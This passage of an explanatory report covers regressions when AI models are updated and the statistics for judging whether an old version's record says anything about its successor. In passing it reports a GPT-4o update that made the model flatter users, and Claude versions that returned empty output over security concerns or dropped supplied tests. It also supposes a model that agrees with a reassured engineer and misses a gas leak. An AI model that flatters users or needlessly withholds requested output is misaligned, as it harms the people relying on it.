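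The same correction changes a result from Yu and colleagues, who report that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 loses only 6.7 per cent of all judgements with UMBRELA. Llama 3 was right on about 23 per cent of the pairs, so the update lost more than a quarter of its correct answers while gaining many more. They also warn that going back to an older, cheaper model loses more than updating does, with a loss of 21.8 per cent when returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3. The difference between 21.8 and 6.7 is about the amount by which accuracy improved, so the larger loss simply reflects the older model's lower accuracy.

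To find out why grades got worse, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models on 4,933 UMBRELA and 6,854 EXAM judgements that had changed from right to wrong. It attributed 31 per cent of the UMBRELA errors to the newer model giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. For EXAM, it attributed a third of the errors to grading slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant, and 18 per cent to final grades that contradicted the model's own sound reasoning.

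These explanations are plausible but weakly supported. Gemini 3.8 Flash analysed mistakes made by models in its own family, including some of its own, and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand. Still, it attributed many of the failures to changes in how the models applied their instructions, which a company might be able to fix by rewriting the instructions.

### Changes in format and habit

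Other studies have found that a model's habits can change while its ability does not. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues published a small comparison of seven Claude models. They worked by hand in Claude's web interface, using 25 prompts on logins and passwords, data validation, and structured output such as JSON, a text format that software can read.

The code for logins and database queries stayed stable from one model to the next, but the output of the JSON tasks changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in metadata. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. An empty result might be the better decision, but a program that expects data would still fail.

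Some of these comparisons are between models of different sizes, such as Haiku and Opus, which a customer would not normally treat as updates to each other. The study shows that such changes occur, but it used too few prompts and runs to give a reliable estimate of how often.

Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked several generations of Claude to write the same program and keep the tests supplied with the request. In Python, Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. In Rust, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all 28 tests, while Opus 4.6 included them.

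Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. A developer who only wants working code would see no difference, but a company whose software runs the tests before accepting the code would have no tests to run. The Haiku results also show that an ability can disappear in one version and return in the next.

A company can sometimes adapt to such changes by rewriting its instructions. Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions in ordinary English into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), written by Tursio staff, describes the tool's move to newer OpenAI models. With its original instructions, the tool passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview.

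GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than GPT-4 and infers less. For example, when a user asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4 sorted the results by date, but GPT-4.1 did so only if the instructions told it to. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks such as "could not find", which the software reading its output could not interpret. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the instructions with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

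Both perfect scores need some caution. The staff had adjusted the original instructions until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so a new model could not score higher, even if it did some things better. The team also rewrote the instructions to fix failures on those same tests, which does not guarantee good answers to other questions. Tripathi and colleagues recognised this limit and built a separate set of 110 questions, based on real customers' use, for future model changes.

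### Small updates and small gains

Two studies appear to disagree on whether small updates are safer than large ones. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller gain in accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that minor updates within a generation were often steadier than major ones, with losses of only 2.3 per cent of all judgements between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

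Arithmetic explains part of the pattern in the 2024 study. The gain in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, so for the same number of changes, a larger gain means fewer negative flips. In the maintenance example, 80 reports changed and the net gain was 20, so there were 50 positive flips and 30 negative flips. If the net gain had been 60 with the same 80 changes, there would have been 70 positive flips and 10 negative flips.

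The loss rate also depends on the denominator. Echterhoff and colleagues divided the number of tasks that the old version got right and the new one got wrong by the total number of tasks, so the rate could hardly be high when the old version had few correct answers to lose. The table gives their results for GSM8K and adds the loss as a share of the old version's correct answers.

| Update | Accuracy | Flips, share of all tasks | Flips, share of old successes |
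|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

The third column supports the original finding that larger gains come with fewer flips. In the last column, the update with the largest gain has the worst rate, because Phi 1 had solved only 3.4 per cent of the problems and its successor failed on most of those.

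The two studies also differ in what counts as a small update. Echterhoff and colleagues compared versions by accuracy. Llama 1 and Llama 2 were almost equally accurate on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, but Llama 2 was a new model trained on more data. On 10 per cent of all the tasks, Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong, a loss similar to that when one of Yan and colleagues' image classifiers replaces its twin. Yu and colleagues compared versions by how close together they were released, and several of Google's Flash models came out within a few months of each other. Successive releases may share most of their training, though Google doesn't publish the weights that would confirm it. If they do, their answers should be similar.

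Echterhoff and colleagues trained each model further on each task, so both versions had a chance to adapt. Yu and colleagues instead used the same instructions for both versions, so their losses include cases where the instructions no longer suited the model, as happened at Tursio before the rewrite.

The results are compatible because an update that barely changes the weights should cause few flips, while an independently trained model with a similar average score can cause many. A customer usually can't tell which kind of update it is getting, and the version number is a weak clue. Sheng and Lu label the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 as minor, but on MATH the new versions missed 20 and 55 per cent, respectively, of the questions the old versions had answered correctly. Yu and colleagues also found that minor updates were less stable with EXAM. Replacing Gemini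 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash lost 4.8 per cent of judgements with UMBRELA and 11.5 per cent with EXAM.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new version to imitate the old version's predictions on tasks the new version got wrong. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of tasks and raised accuracy from 73 to 80 per cent. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips rose slightly. The method requires access to the weights of both versions, so customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider to use it.

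### Real changes and chance

Most of these studies ran each version once on each task, so some of the flips they counted may be due to chance. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 maintenance reports are borderline, and each version has a 50% chance of handling any one of them correctly. Comparing one run of each version would produce about 25 apparent negative flips and 25 positive ones, although neither version is better at any of these reports. Chance could explain most of the 30 losses in the example.

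Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem. Jacopin found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical output every time at that setting, while Mistral Medium gave 50 different outputs in 50 runs. Mistral Medium kept every supplied Rust test in all 50 runs, but in a separate single run with a smaller set of tests, it left them all out. Someone who had seen only that run would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The results for Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 also come from one run each, although all three agree.

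Even if a model's output is repeatable, a tiny, meaningless difference in the new weights can change a borderline answer. A user who runs the models in exactly the same way would see the flips Sheng and Lu found, but those flips don't show how much the chance of success has changed on each task.

An analyst can separate the two by running each task several times. Sheng and Lu describe a method from Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) that adapts the reliable change index for this purpose. Clinical psychologists use the index to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's normal unreliability would explain. Cacioli applies it to repeated runs of a model and argues that the result is more reliable than a flip rate based on single runs.

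A simple version of the calculation runs a task *n* times on each version and divides the change in the success rate by the change that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the success rate across all runs of both versions. Statisticians usually treat a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a real change. Suppose the old version flags an urgent report correctly in 18 of 20 runs. If the new version does so in 9 of 20, *z* is −3.0, which is strong evidence that it is worse at flagging that report. If it does so in 15 of 20, *z* is −1.2, and chance could easily explain the drop.

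Running each version 20 times on 2,000 reports takes 80,000 runs, compared with 4,000 for a single comparison. The company could rerun only the 80 reports whose results changed, which takes 3,200 runs. It should leave the original runs out of the calculation, because it used them to choose the reports. This approach would still miss any report on which the new version has become less reliable but happened to succeed the first time.

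The large changes in these studies are too big to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues repeated their tests of the Gemini Flash models three times and found that average agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, while GPT-5 Mini's losses were 200 times that. They assumed that OpenAI's models are about as stable. But individual grades can change in both directions from run to run while the average stays steady, so chance could account for part of a small figure such as the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

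It is unclear what should count as a flip in open-ended writing. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, and counted any fall in the score as a negative flip. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose slightly, but 49 per cent of the summaries scored lower. Small random changes to every summary would produce roughly the same result, and few readers would notice them.

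### A fault that average scores missed

Average scores can also miss a change that nobody has tested for. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI later said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users who tried the new version in a trial had generally liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

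Trials based on users' preferences are poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like agreement. Ordinary benchmarks also miss it if their questions have a fixed answer and don't hint at what the user hopes to hear. The model could keep all its old scores and still behave worse with users who want encouragement for a bad idea.

The same thing could happen with maintenance reports. An engineer might write, "There's a faint smell of gas, but it's probably nothing." The old version flags the report, and a more agreeable version accepts the engineer's view and treats it as routine. Suppose 2 per cent of reports contain this kind of reassurance and the new version fails on a quarter of them, while its error rate on all the others stays at 0.3 per cent. The overall error rate becomes

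0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0079

which is more than double the old rate. If the company's test reports are all neutrally worded, the two versions will appear equally good.

OpenAI could undo the update because it still had the old weights, whereas a plant has to retrain an operator who has picked up a bad habit. But only OpenAI could decide to go back, so anyone whose work depended on the model had to wait for it to do so.

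### Why organisations update anyway

Staying with the old version also has a drawback. In the maintenance example, refusing the update would leave the company with 20 more errors in every 2,000 reports. The new version's errors would be fewer but unfamiliar, and reviewers could learn to catch them with time.

Over several releases, the gains usually outweigh the losses. Yu and colleagues' results allow 16 comparisons between the oldest and newest models in four commercial lines, using two sets of instructions and two years of queries. The newest model agreed with the human graders more often in 13 of them, even though nobody had adjusted the instructions to suit it. With the UMBRELA instructions on the 2019 queries, Gemini Flash Lite improved from 45 to 54 per cent between versions 2.5 and 3.5, and OpenAI's Nano line improved from 39 to 51 per cent between versions 4.1 and 5.4. The three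 exceptions were all in OpenAI's Mini line, where agreement fell between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.4 Mini by 21 and 23 points with UMBRELA, and by 2 points with EXAM on the 2020 queries. Claude's smaller models also improved on Jacopin's programming task. Haiku 3 wrote Rust code that would not run, while Haiku 4.5 passed all the tests.

Customers of commercial models often have to move anyway, because the provider shuts the old version down. Tripathi and colleagues report that on 6 June 2024 OpenAI announced it would shut down GPT-4-32k, which Tursio was using, on 6 June 2025. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but on 14 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down on 14 July, three months later. The company then moved to GPT-4.1, so it had to move twice in little more than a year.

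A short deadline makes each flip harder to deal with. Tursio had three months to find the failures, rewrite its instructions and test them again, for a product that makes an average of 33 model calls per user question. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid such deadlines because nobody can withdraw the weights, but it has to maintain the system itself and misses the gains from newer versions unless it switches.

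Customers with enough notice can also skip a version. A developer who had moved directly from Haiku 3 to Haiku 4.5 would never have used the version that removed the Python tests. The risk of waiting is that the provider may retire the old version before a better one arrives.

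## How much an old version's record says about the new one

When a provider retires a model, a customer may have thousands of checked results from the old version and none from the new one. How useful the old results are depends on how the customer views the update. It can treat the new version as a new operator and start a new record, as repaired software and keep the whole record, or as another product from the same developer and keep part of it.

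### What a failure-free record supports

Suppose the maintenance company uses a model only to decide whether a report describes a gas leak. Engineers check 4,602 of the old version's decisions and find no mistakes. The version's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still unknown, but a version that failed often would almost certainly have made at least one mistake in that many decisions.

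Bayesian inference puts numbers on this. An analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible pfd before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every pfd from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a report for Finland's nuclear regulator, give the results after *n* failure-free tasks:

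probability that pfd ≤ *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>

expected pfd = 1 / (*n* + 2)

With *n* = 4,602 and *p* = 0.001, the probability is 99 per cent. The expected pfd is 1/4,604, or 0.00022. A target of 0.001 is realistic for important equipment. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that it was the target for the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain.

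Demonstrating a lower pfd adds many more tasks than raising the confidence level. For a target of 0.001, 90 per cent confidence takes 2,301 failure-free tasks and 99.9 per cent takes 6,904. For a target of 0.0001 at 99 per cent confidence, the company would need 46,049, and one of its engineers would have to check every decision.

Under the uniform prior, if a model has completed *n* tasks without a failure, the chance that the next *s* tasks are also free of failures is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *s* + 1). After 4,602 tasks without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 4,602 is therefore about 50%.

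### Starting again

A company that treats the new version as a new operator ignores the old record and returns to the uniform prior. The new version's expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 0.5 before any tests, 0.083 after 10 failure-free tasks and 0.0010 after 1,000. The company needs a total of 4,602 failure-free tasks on the new version to regain 99 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 0.001.

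The case for discounting an old version's record is that people can know little about a change before testing it. Korhonen and colleagues describe a rule that Parnas and colleagues proposed in 1990 for safety-critical software, under which a developer who finds a fault during a test must correct it and restart the whole test, because the repaired program may be slightly better or much worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure that the repair caused. Giving an AI model new weights is usually a much bigger change than correcting a line of code.

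Nobody who buys a successor to a good model expects it to fail half the time. Analysts don't expect that of a newly licensed reactor crew either, and they normally assign it the human error probability of a typical crew.

Starting again also discards failures. Suppose the old version gets its first report wrong, and the developer corrects the fault. Under the restart rule, the company needs 4,603 more failure-free tasks, or 4,604 in all (the rule uses a slightly different formula, which adds one task). If the company counts the failure against the repaired version, it needs 6,635 in all, by Korhonen and colleagues' figures. A developer could also exploit the restart rule by resubmitting slightly altered versions until one passed by luck.

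### Keeping the whole record

A company that treats the new version as repaired software adds its results to the old ones. After *n* failure-free tasks by the new version, the expected pfd is

1 / (4,602 + *n* + 2)

This is 0.00022 before any tests and 0.00018 after 1,000.

The argument for relying on the old version's record is strongest when the change is small and its effects are easy to trace. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers often build trust in a new design by changing little of an old one. They replace the weakest part, test the replacement by itself, and conclude that the whole has improved. Some changes to a deployed system are similarly small, such as moving the company's logs to a new server while leaving the model and its inputs alone. Discarding 4,602 checked decisions after such a change would be wasteful.

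Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, make a similar point about software generally. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but this is rare. Evidence about a slightly different system is therefore still relevant, though it is hard to say how much relevance it has lost.

Full carry-over treats the two versions' pfds as equal, which Korhonen and colleagues consider probably unrealistic when the software has changed. It also makes the estimate slow to react. Suppose the new version gets 10 of its first 200 reports wrong. Those reports alone give a pfd of about 0.05, but the combined record gives 11/4,804, or 0.0023, which is about a twentieth as high because it includes so many of the old version's successes.

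A developer also cannot improve a language model by replacing one weak part, because training usually adjusts many weights together and each weight affects many tasks. Applying the old version's record in full to the new one is therefore much easier to defend when only the system around the model has changed than when the model itself has.

### Keeping part of the record

Developers often reuse data, methods, tests and staff from one model to the next, so an old version's good record is evidence about what the developer can do, even though the new model's weights are different. This is the best reason for counting part of that record when judging the new version.

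The simplest way to use the old version's record is to discount it. If the company counts each old task as a tenth of a task, 4,602 successes become 460 and the expected pfd before any new tests is 0.0022. Confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 drops from 99 to 37 per cent, and the company needs 4,142 new failure-free tasks to return to 99 per cent. Statisticians call a prior built in this way a power prior. The company has to justify the weight, but with only one past update it has almost no basis for choosing a tenth over a half or a hundredth.

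A hierarchical model replaces the chosen weight with an estimate from several earlier products. The analyst assumes that each version's pfd comes from the same unknown distribution, uses the old versions' records to learn about that distribution, and predicts the next version's pfd. Nuclear analysts have used such models for plant equipment. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, object that the analyst needs prior beliefs about the distribution itself, which few people can justify, and that the products must be truly similar.

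Littlewood and Strigini use a simple calculation to show how slowly evidence from past products builds up. If a developer's last *k* products all met their target, and the analyst began with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2). That is 2 in 3 after one success and 11 in 12 after ten. They think even this is probably optimistic, because no one has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

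Korhonen and colleagues also describe a model in which the pfd can jump whenever the software is modified. The new value depends on the old one, so earlier tests still provide some evidence. In their example, a system fails three times in 4,900 tests, is repaired after each failure, and passes the last 400 tests. They assume each repair is equally likely to make the system better or worse. The model gives a 95 per cent chance that the final pfd is below 0.0020. With a uniform prior, the corresponding limit is 0.0016 if the analyst pools all 4,900 tests and 0.0074 if only the last 400 are counted. The model's result depends heavily on the size of the jumps, which the analyst has to assume.

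The table compares the expected pfd of the new gas-leak model under each approach.

| Failure-free tasks by the new version | Start again | Count old tasks as a tenth | Keep the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.00022 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0021 | 0.00022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00068 | 0.00018 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00007 |

Before testing, the highest estimate is more than 2,000 times the lowest. After 10,000 failure-free tasks, the two differ by less than half. The choice matters most when a company has to decide whether to switch after very little testing.

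### A bound from two beliefs

Many engineers would argue that they know the old system well and are fairly sure the new one is at least as good, rather than use a uniform prior or an arbitrary discount. Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to work out what can be concluded from that argument. In this method, an assessor states only the beliefs he or she can justify, then calculates the worst result consistent with them.

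The assessor in the gas-leak example has two beliefs. One is 99 per cent confidence that the old version's pfd is at most 0.001. The other is a no-worse claim, held with 90 per cent confidence, that the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's. If both are true, the new version's pfd is also at most 0.001. The assessor has 1 per cent doubt about one belief and 10 per cent about the other. In the worst case these doubts do not overlap, so the chance that both beliefs are true is

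1 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89

The beliefs say nothing about the pfd in the other 11 per cent of cases, so the worst possibility is that the new version always fails. In the 89 per cent, the worst possibility is a pfd of exactly 0.001. The highest expected pfd before testing is therefore

0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.11

One correct decision rules out a version that always fails. To find the new worst case, the assessor looks for the bad pfd, *z*, that would do the most damage to the estimate. If *z* is very high, the version would probably have failed in testing. If *z* is very low, it hardly matters. After *n* failure-free tasks, the expected pfd is

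*E* = [0.11 × *z*(1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>] / [0.11 × (1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.89 × 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>]

and it is highest when *z* = 1 − (1 − *E*) × *n*/(*n* + 1). After 10 tasks, the most damaging *z* is 0.096. A version that bad gets through 10 tasks 37 per cent of the time, so the tests leave a real chance that the company has one, and *E* is 0.0051. After 1,000 tasks, *z* is 0.002 and *E* is 0.00104. After 10,000, *E* is 0.001 to three decimal places.

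The old record is most useful at the start. After 10 failure-free tasks, the conservative bound based on it is 0.0051, a sixteenth of the 0.083 that the company gets by starting again. The tests mainly have to rule out the 11 per cent of bad cases, and a few tasks are enough to rule out the worst of them. The two figures are equal after about 950 tasks. Beyond that, starting again gives the lower figure, which after 10,000 tasks is a tenth of the conservative bound.

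### Why the bound stops at 0.001

No number of successes can bring this bound below 0.001. The assessor has said that the old version's pfd is probably at most 0.001 and that the new version is probably no worse, which allows both pfds to be exactly 0.001. A version with that pfd would complete 10,000 tasks without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts, but such a run would still be consistent with the stated beliefs, because they don't require any probability on a lower pfd.

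Being more confident that the new version is no worse than the old one does not remove the limit. The table gives the bound for three levels of confidence. The last column uses the same method, but with all the information the record gives about the old version instead of just the 99 per cent limit.

| Failure-free tasks by the new version | 50% confident | 90% confident | Certain | 90% confident, full old distribution |
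|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 | 0.00024 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.00011 |

After 1,000 checked decisions, an assessor who is 50 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one gets almost the same answer as an assessor who is certain of it. A company that can check that many decisions so has little reason to argue about whether its confidence in the claim should be 80 or 90 per cent.

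The last column is more useful because the old record supports more than one statement about the pfd. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tasks also give 90 per cent confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005. An assessor who uses the full distribution gets a bound of 0.00024 after 1,000 tasks, less than a quarter of the figure from starting again. The bound still cannot fall below 0.000023. In the worst case for a 10 per cent doubt, the new version falls short exactly where the old version's pfd was lowest, so the assessor can give the new version no credit for the best tenth of the old distribution.

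Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can remove the limit by stating some probability that the old system is perfect. If the assessor gives even odds that the old version never fails, and also holds the other two beliefs, the bound after 10,000 tasks falls to 0.000037. This is reasonable for a simple program that engineers can analyse completely, but it is hard to justify for a language model that has to read whatever an engineer types, and 4,602 correct answers do not come close to showing that the model never fails.

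### Why certainty of improvement is not enough

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's distribution as the prior for a new version can be optimistic once the new version starts passing tests, even if the new version is certainly no worse. This is because a moderately bad version can be harder to detect than a very bad one.

Suppose the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, and the new version is never worse. If the two versions always have the same pfd, 1,000 failure-free tasks by the new version practically rule out 0.01, and its expected pfd falls to 0.0001. Now suppose the new version's pfd is 0.002 when the old one's is 0.01, and 0.0001 otherwise. The new version is still never worse than the old one, and it is better than in the first case. But a version with a pfd of 0.002 completes 1,000 tasks without failure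 about 14 per cent of the time, so the tests do not rule it out. The expected pfd after the same 1,000 successes is 0.00035, more than three times as high.

In the gas-leak example, using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one is the same as full carry-over. After 1,000 failure-free tasks, the resulting estimate is almost identical to the worst case for a new version that is certainly no worse than the old one. After 10,000 tasks, the estimate is 0.000068 and the worst case is 0.000079. After 100,000, the worst case is twice the estimate. The error is small for most companies, but it grows as the claimed pfd gets lower and is largest for the systems that most need a cautious estimate.

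### When a longer old record stops helping

Salako and colleagues ask how many new tests an assessor needs to be 95 per cent confident that a system meets a target. Their example is a self-driving car that has already driven in one city and will now drive in another. The target is one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car does 100 times better than this in each city, and 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one.

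Without using the first city at all, the assessor needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the second. The formula in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* gives these approximate requirements when the assessor does use it:

| Fatality-free miles in the old city | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 110 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

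A moderately long record cuts the new testing needed by more than three-quarters, but a very long one increases it. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow a 5 per cent chance that the old city was almost perfectly safe for the car and the new one just misses the target. Each further safe mile in the old city makes this possibility more likely relative to the others. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this, and they agree that experience would not usually support it. They advise an assessor who gets this result to look for evidence that rules the possibility out, and to state that evidence as a further belief. They also warn against choosing whichever set of beliefs gives the most favourable answer.

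An excellent old version of a model is difficult to match. If its pfd is at most 0.001, an update can correct mistakes on at most 1 task in 1,000, so the new version is no worse only if its negative flips are just as rare. In Yu and colleagues' tests, even the steadiest commercial update had negative flips on 2.3 per cent of all judgements, which is 23 times that limit, although some of those flips were probably chance and grading search results is harder than spotting a gas leak. The claim that an update is no worse is easiest to believe when the old version was mediocre, but a mediocre record also gives the least assurance about the new version.

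### What could justify a no-worse claim about a model

Engineers often claim informally that a new version is no worse than the old one, but Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which practitioners have put a number on their confidence in such a claim. Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that might support one, and these vary greatly in strength when the system contains a language model.

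The strongest claim applies when engineers keep the old system and add a safeguard. If the company keeps the old model and adds a word filter that flags every report containing "gas" or "leak", the new system cannot miss a leak that the old one caught, whatever the pfd was. The filter will cause more false alarms, though, so the claim covers only failures that the safeguard cannot create. Salako and colleagues note that added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less reliable, so confidence in the claim should still be below 100 per cent.

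The repair of a known defect is another basis for confidence in a new version. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously assume 50 per cent confidence that the repaired version is no worse than the old one, because programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. That is sensible for conventional software, but retraining a model to fix one fault may change its answers to many unrelated questions, so the record of programmers' repairs is weak evidence about retrained models.

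The third is that the developer built the new version with better methods. Release announcements usually give this kind of evidence. Salako and colleagues point out that it concerns the products of the two methods in general, so a good method can still produce an unusually poor product. For language models, the closest thing to a measured frequency of improvement is Yu and colleagues' finding that the newest model beat the oldest in 13 of 16 comparisons. Assuming independent comparisons and a uniform prior, the chance that the next one also favours the newest model is 14 in 18, or 78 per cent. At that level of confidence, the conservative bound in the gas-leak example is 0.23 before testing and 0.0011 after 1,000 failure-free tasks.

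Even 78 per cent may be too high, because the comparisons overlapped and spanned several releases instead of one update. They also measured average agreement with graders, whereas the no-worse claim is about the pfd on the company's own reports. A company could build up its own record of updates. But if it began with no opinion about updates, it would need eight in a row that were no worse before it could be 90 per cent confident in the next. It would also have to test each of the eight thoroughly to find out whether it was no worse.

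### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat the tasks as independent, meaning that once the pfd is known, the result of one task doesn't help predict the next. But reports in a real company often come in groups. If the 4,602 reports were about 460 standard forms with ten near-identical copies of each, the company would in effect have only 460 tests, and the expected pfd would be 0.0022, ten times the earlier figure.

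Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is only mostly sure of independence. In their example, the assessor gives a 5 per cent chance that failures tend to follow failures, and a 5 per cent chance that they tend to follow successes. At first, the cautious assessor's confidence that the system meets the target pfd of 0.0001 rises almost as fast as it would under independence. Then it peaks and falls towards zero, although the system has still not failed.

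The explanation is an extreme kind of clustering, in which every result in a test run is the same as the first. Such a system with a pfd of 0.01 would pass a test of any length 99 times in 100. Ordinary systems, even good ones, become less likely to have avoided every failure as the tests continue, so after enough failure-free tests the clustered system is the best remaining explanation. When Salako and Zhao removed the possibility that failures follow failures, confidence rose to certainty as usual. The possibility that failures follow successes made no visible difference.

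A deployed model's failures can also cluster, as Claude's did during the routing fault of 2025, so a batch of error-free reports from one afternoon is weaker evidence than the same number spread over several weeks and depots. Salako and Zhao suggest that an assessor who sees a very long failure-free run should check for other explanations, such as test cases that are too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures.

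### A record for the wrong tasks

An old record is also weak evidence about the new version if the mix of tasks has changed, and companies often give a better model more varied work. The same is true when an unchanged version moves to a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies to one system in two environments, when the new one is claimed to be no harder than the old. Such a claim proved wrong for the European launcher Ariane 5, which reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the belief that it would face no harsher conditions.

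A record can mislead even when the mix of reports is right. Suppose 1 report in 100 describes a gas leak, so the 4,602 reports include only about 46 leaks. A version that misses one leak in ten and makes no other errors would still have a pfd of 0.001. If the company mainly cares about missed leaks, it should treat leak reports as a separate task. With 46 leak reports and no failures, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/48, or about 2 per cent.

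Testers can avoid underestimating the pfd by including a larger share of difficult cases than the model will meet in practice. Salako and colleagues show that the measured pfd is then higher than the real one, as long as the failure rate for each type of task stays the same and the testers have correctly identified the difficult types. In the earlier example of typed and handwritten reports, a test with 30% handwritten reports gives a pfd of 0.0067, while the real one is 0.0029. After an update, though, the handwritten reports may no longer be the difficult ones, and the same test could then give a pfd lower than the real one.

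### Proven in use

In industry, the argument that a system is safe because it has already worked well is called "proven in use". Salako and colleagues report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such evidence only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. They find this too strict for minor changes. Railway engineers use a looser argument, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This amounts to a no-worse claim.

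For a language model, the strict condition is a sensible default when the weights change, but it is too strict when the company has changed only something unrelated to the answers. A dated snapshot doing the same work under the same instructions comes close to meeting the condition, and its record becomes more informative with each checked task. An alias may not meet the condition at all, because its record may combine results from several versions under one name.

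An operator's skill fades between drills, so an analyst has good reason to count last year's results less than last week's. If a model's weights, instructions and tasks have stayed the same, a correct decision from last year counts as much as one from today. After an update, all of the model's earlier results count somewhat less, however recent they are.

Suppose the company's 4,602 failure-free decisions came through an alias, and the provider redirected the alias to a new version after the first 3,000. If the company restarts its count from that date, the current version has 1,602 successes, and confidence that its pfd is at most 0.001 is 80 per cent instead of 99. The company can do this calculation only if it saved the model's identity with each decision, or at least the date of the change.

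## What existing rules require when a model or its software changes

A company decides for itself whether to restart its count when a provider redirects an alias. Companies that make medical devices, medicines or vehicles have less choice, because regulators control how a product may change after approval. Reactor operators requalify mainly on a fixed schedule, whereas the rules for software mostly apply when someone changes the product and someone must decide whether the old approval still covers it. Regulators differ on what counts as a change, who decides whether it matters, what evidence is then required, and whether a company can get changes approved in advance.

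### Four sets of rules and their legal force

In the United States, a company normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device, and again before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. On 29 December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describing changes it intends to make later and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make those changes without another submission. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the three-part plan. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the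 law.

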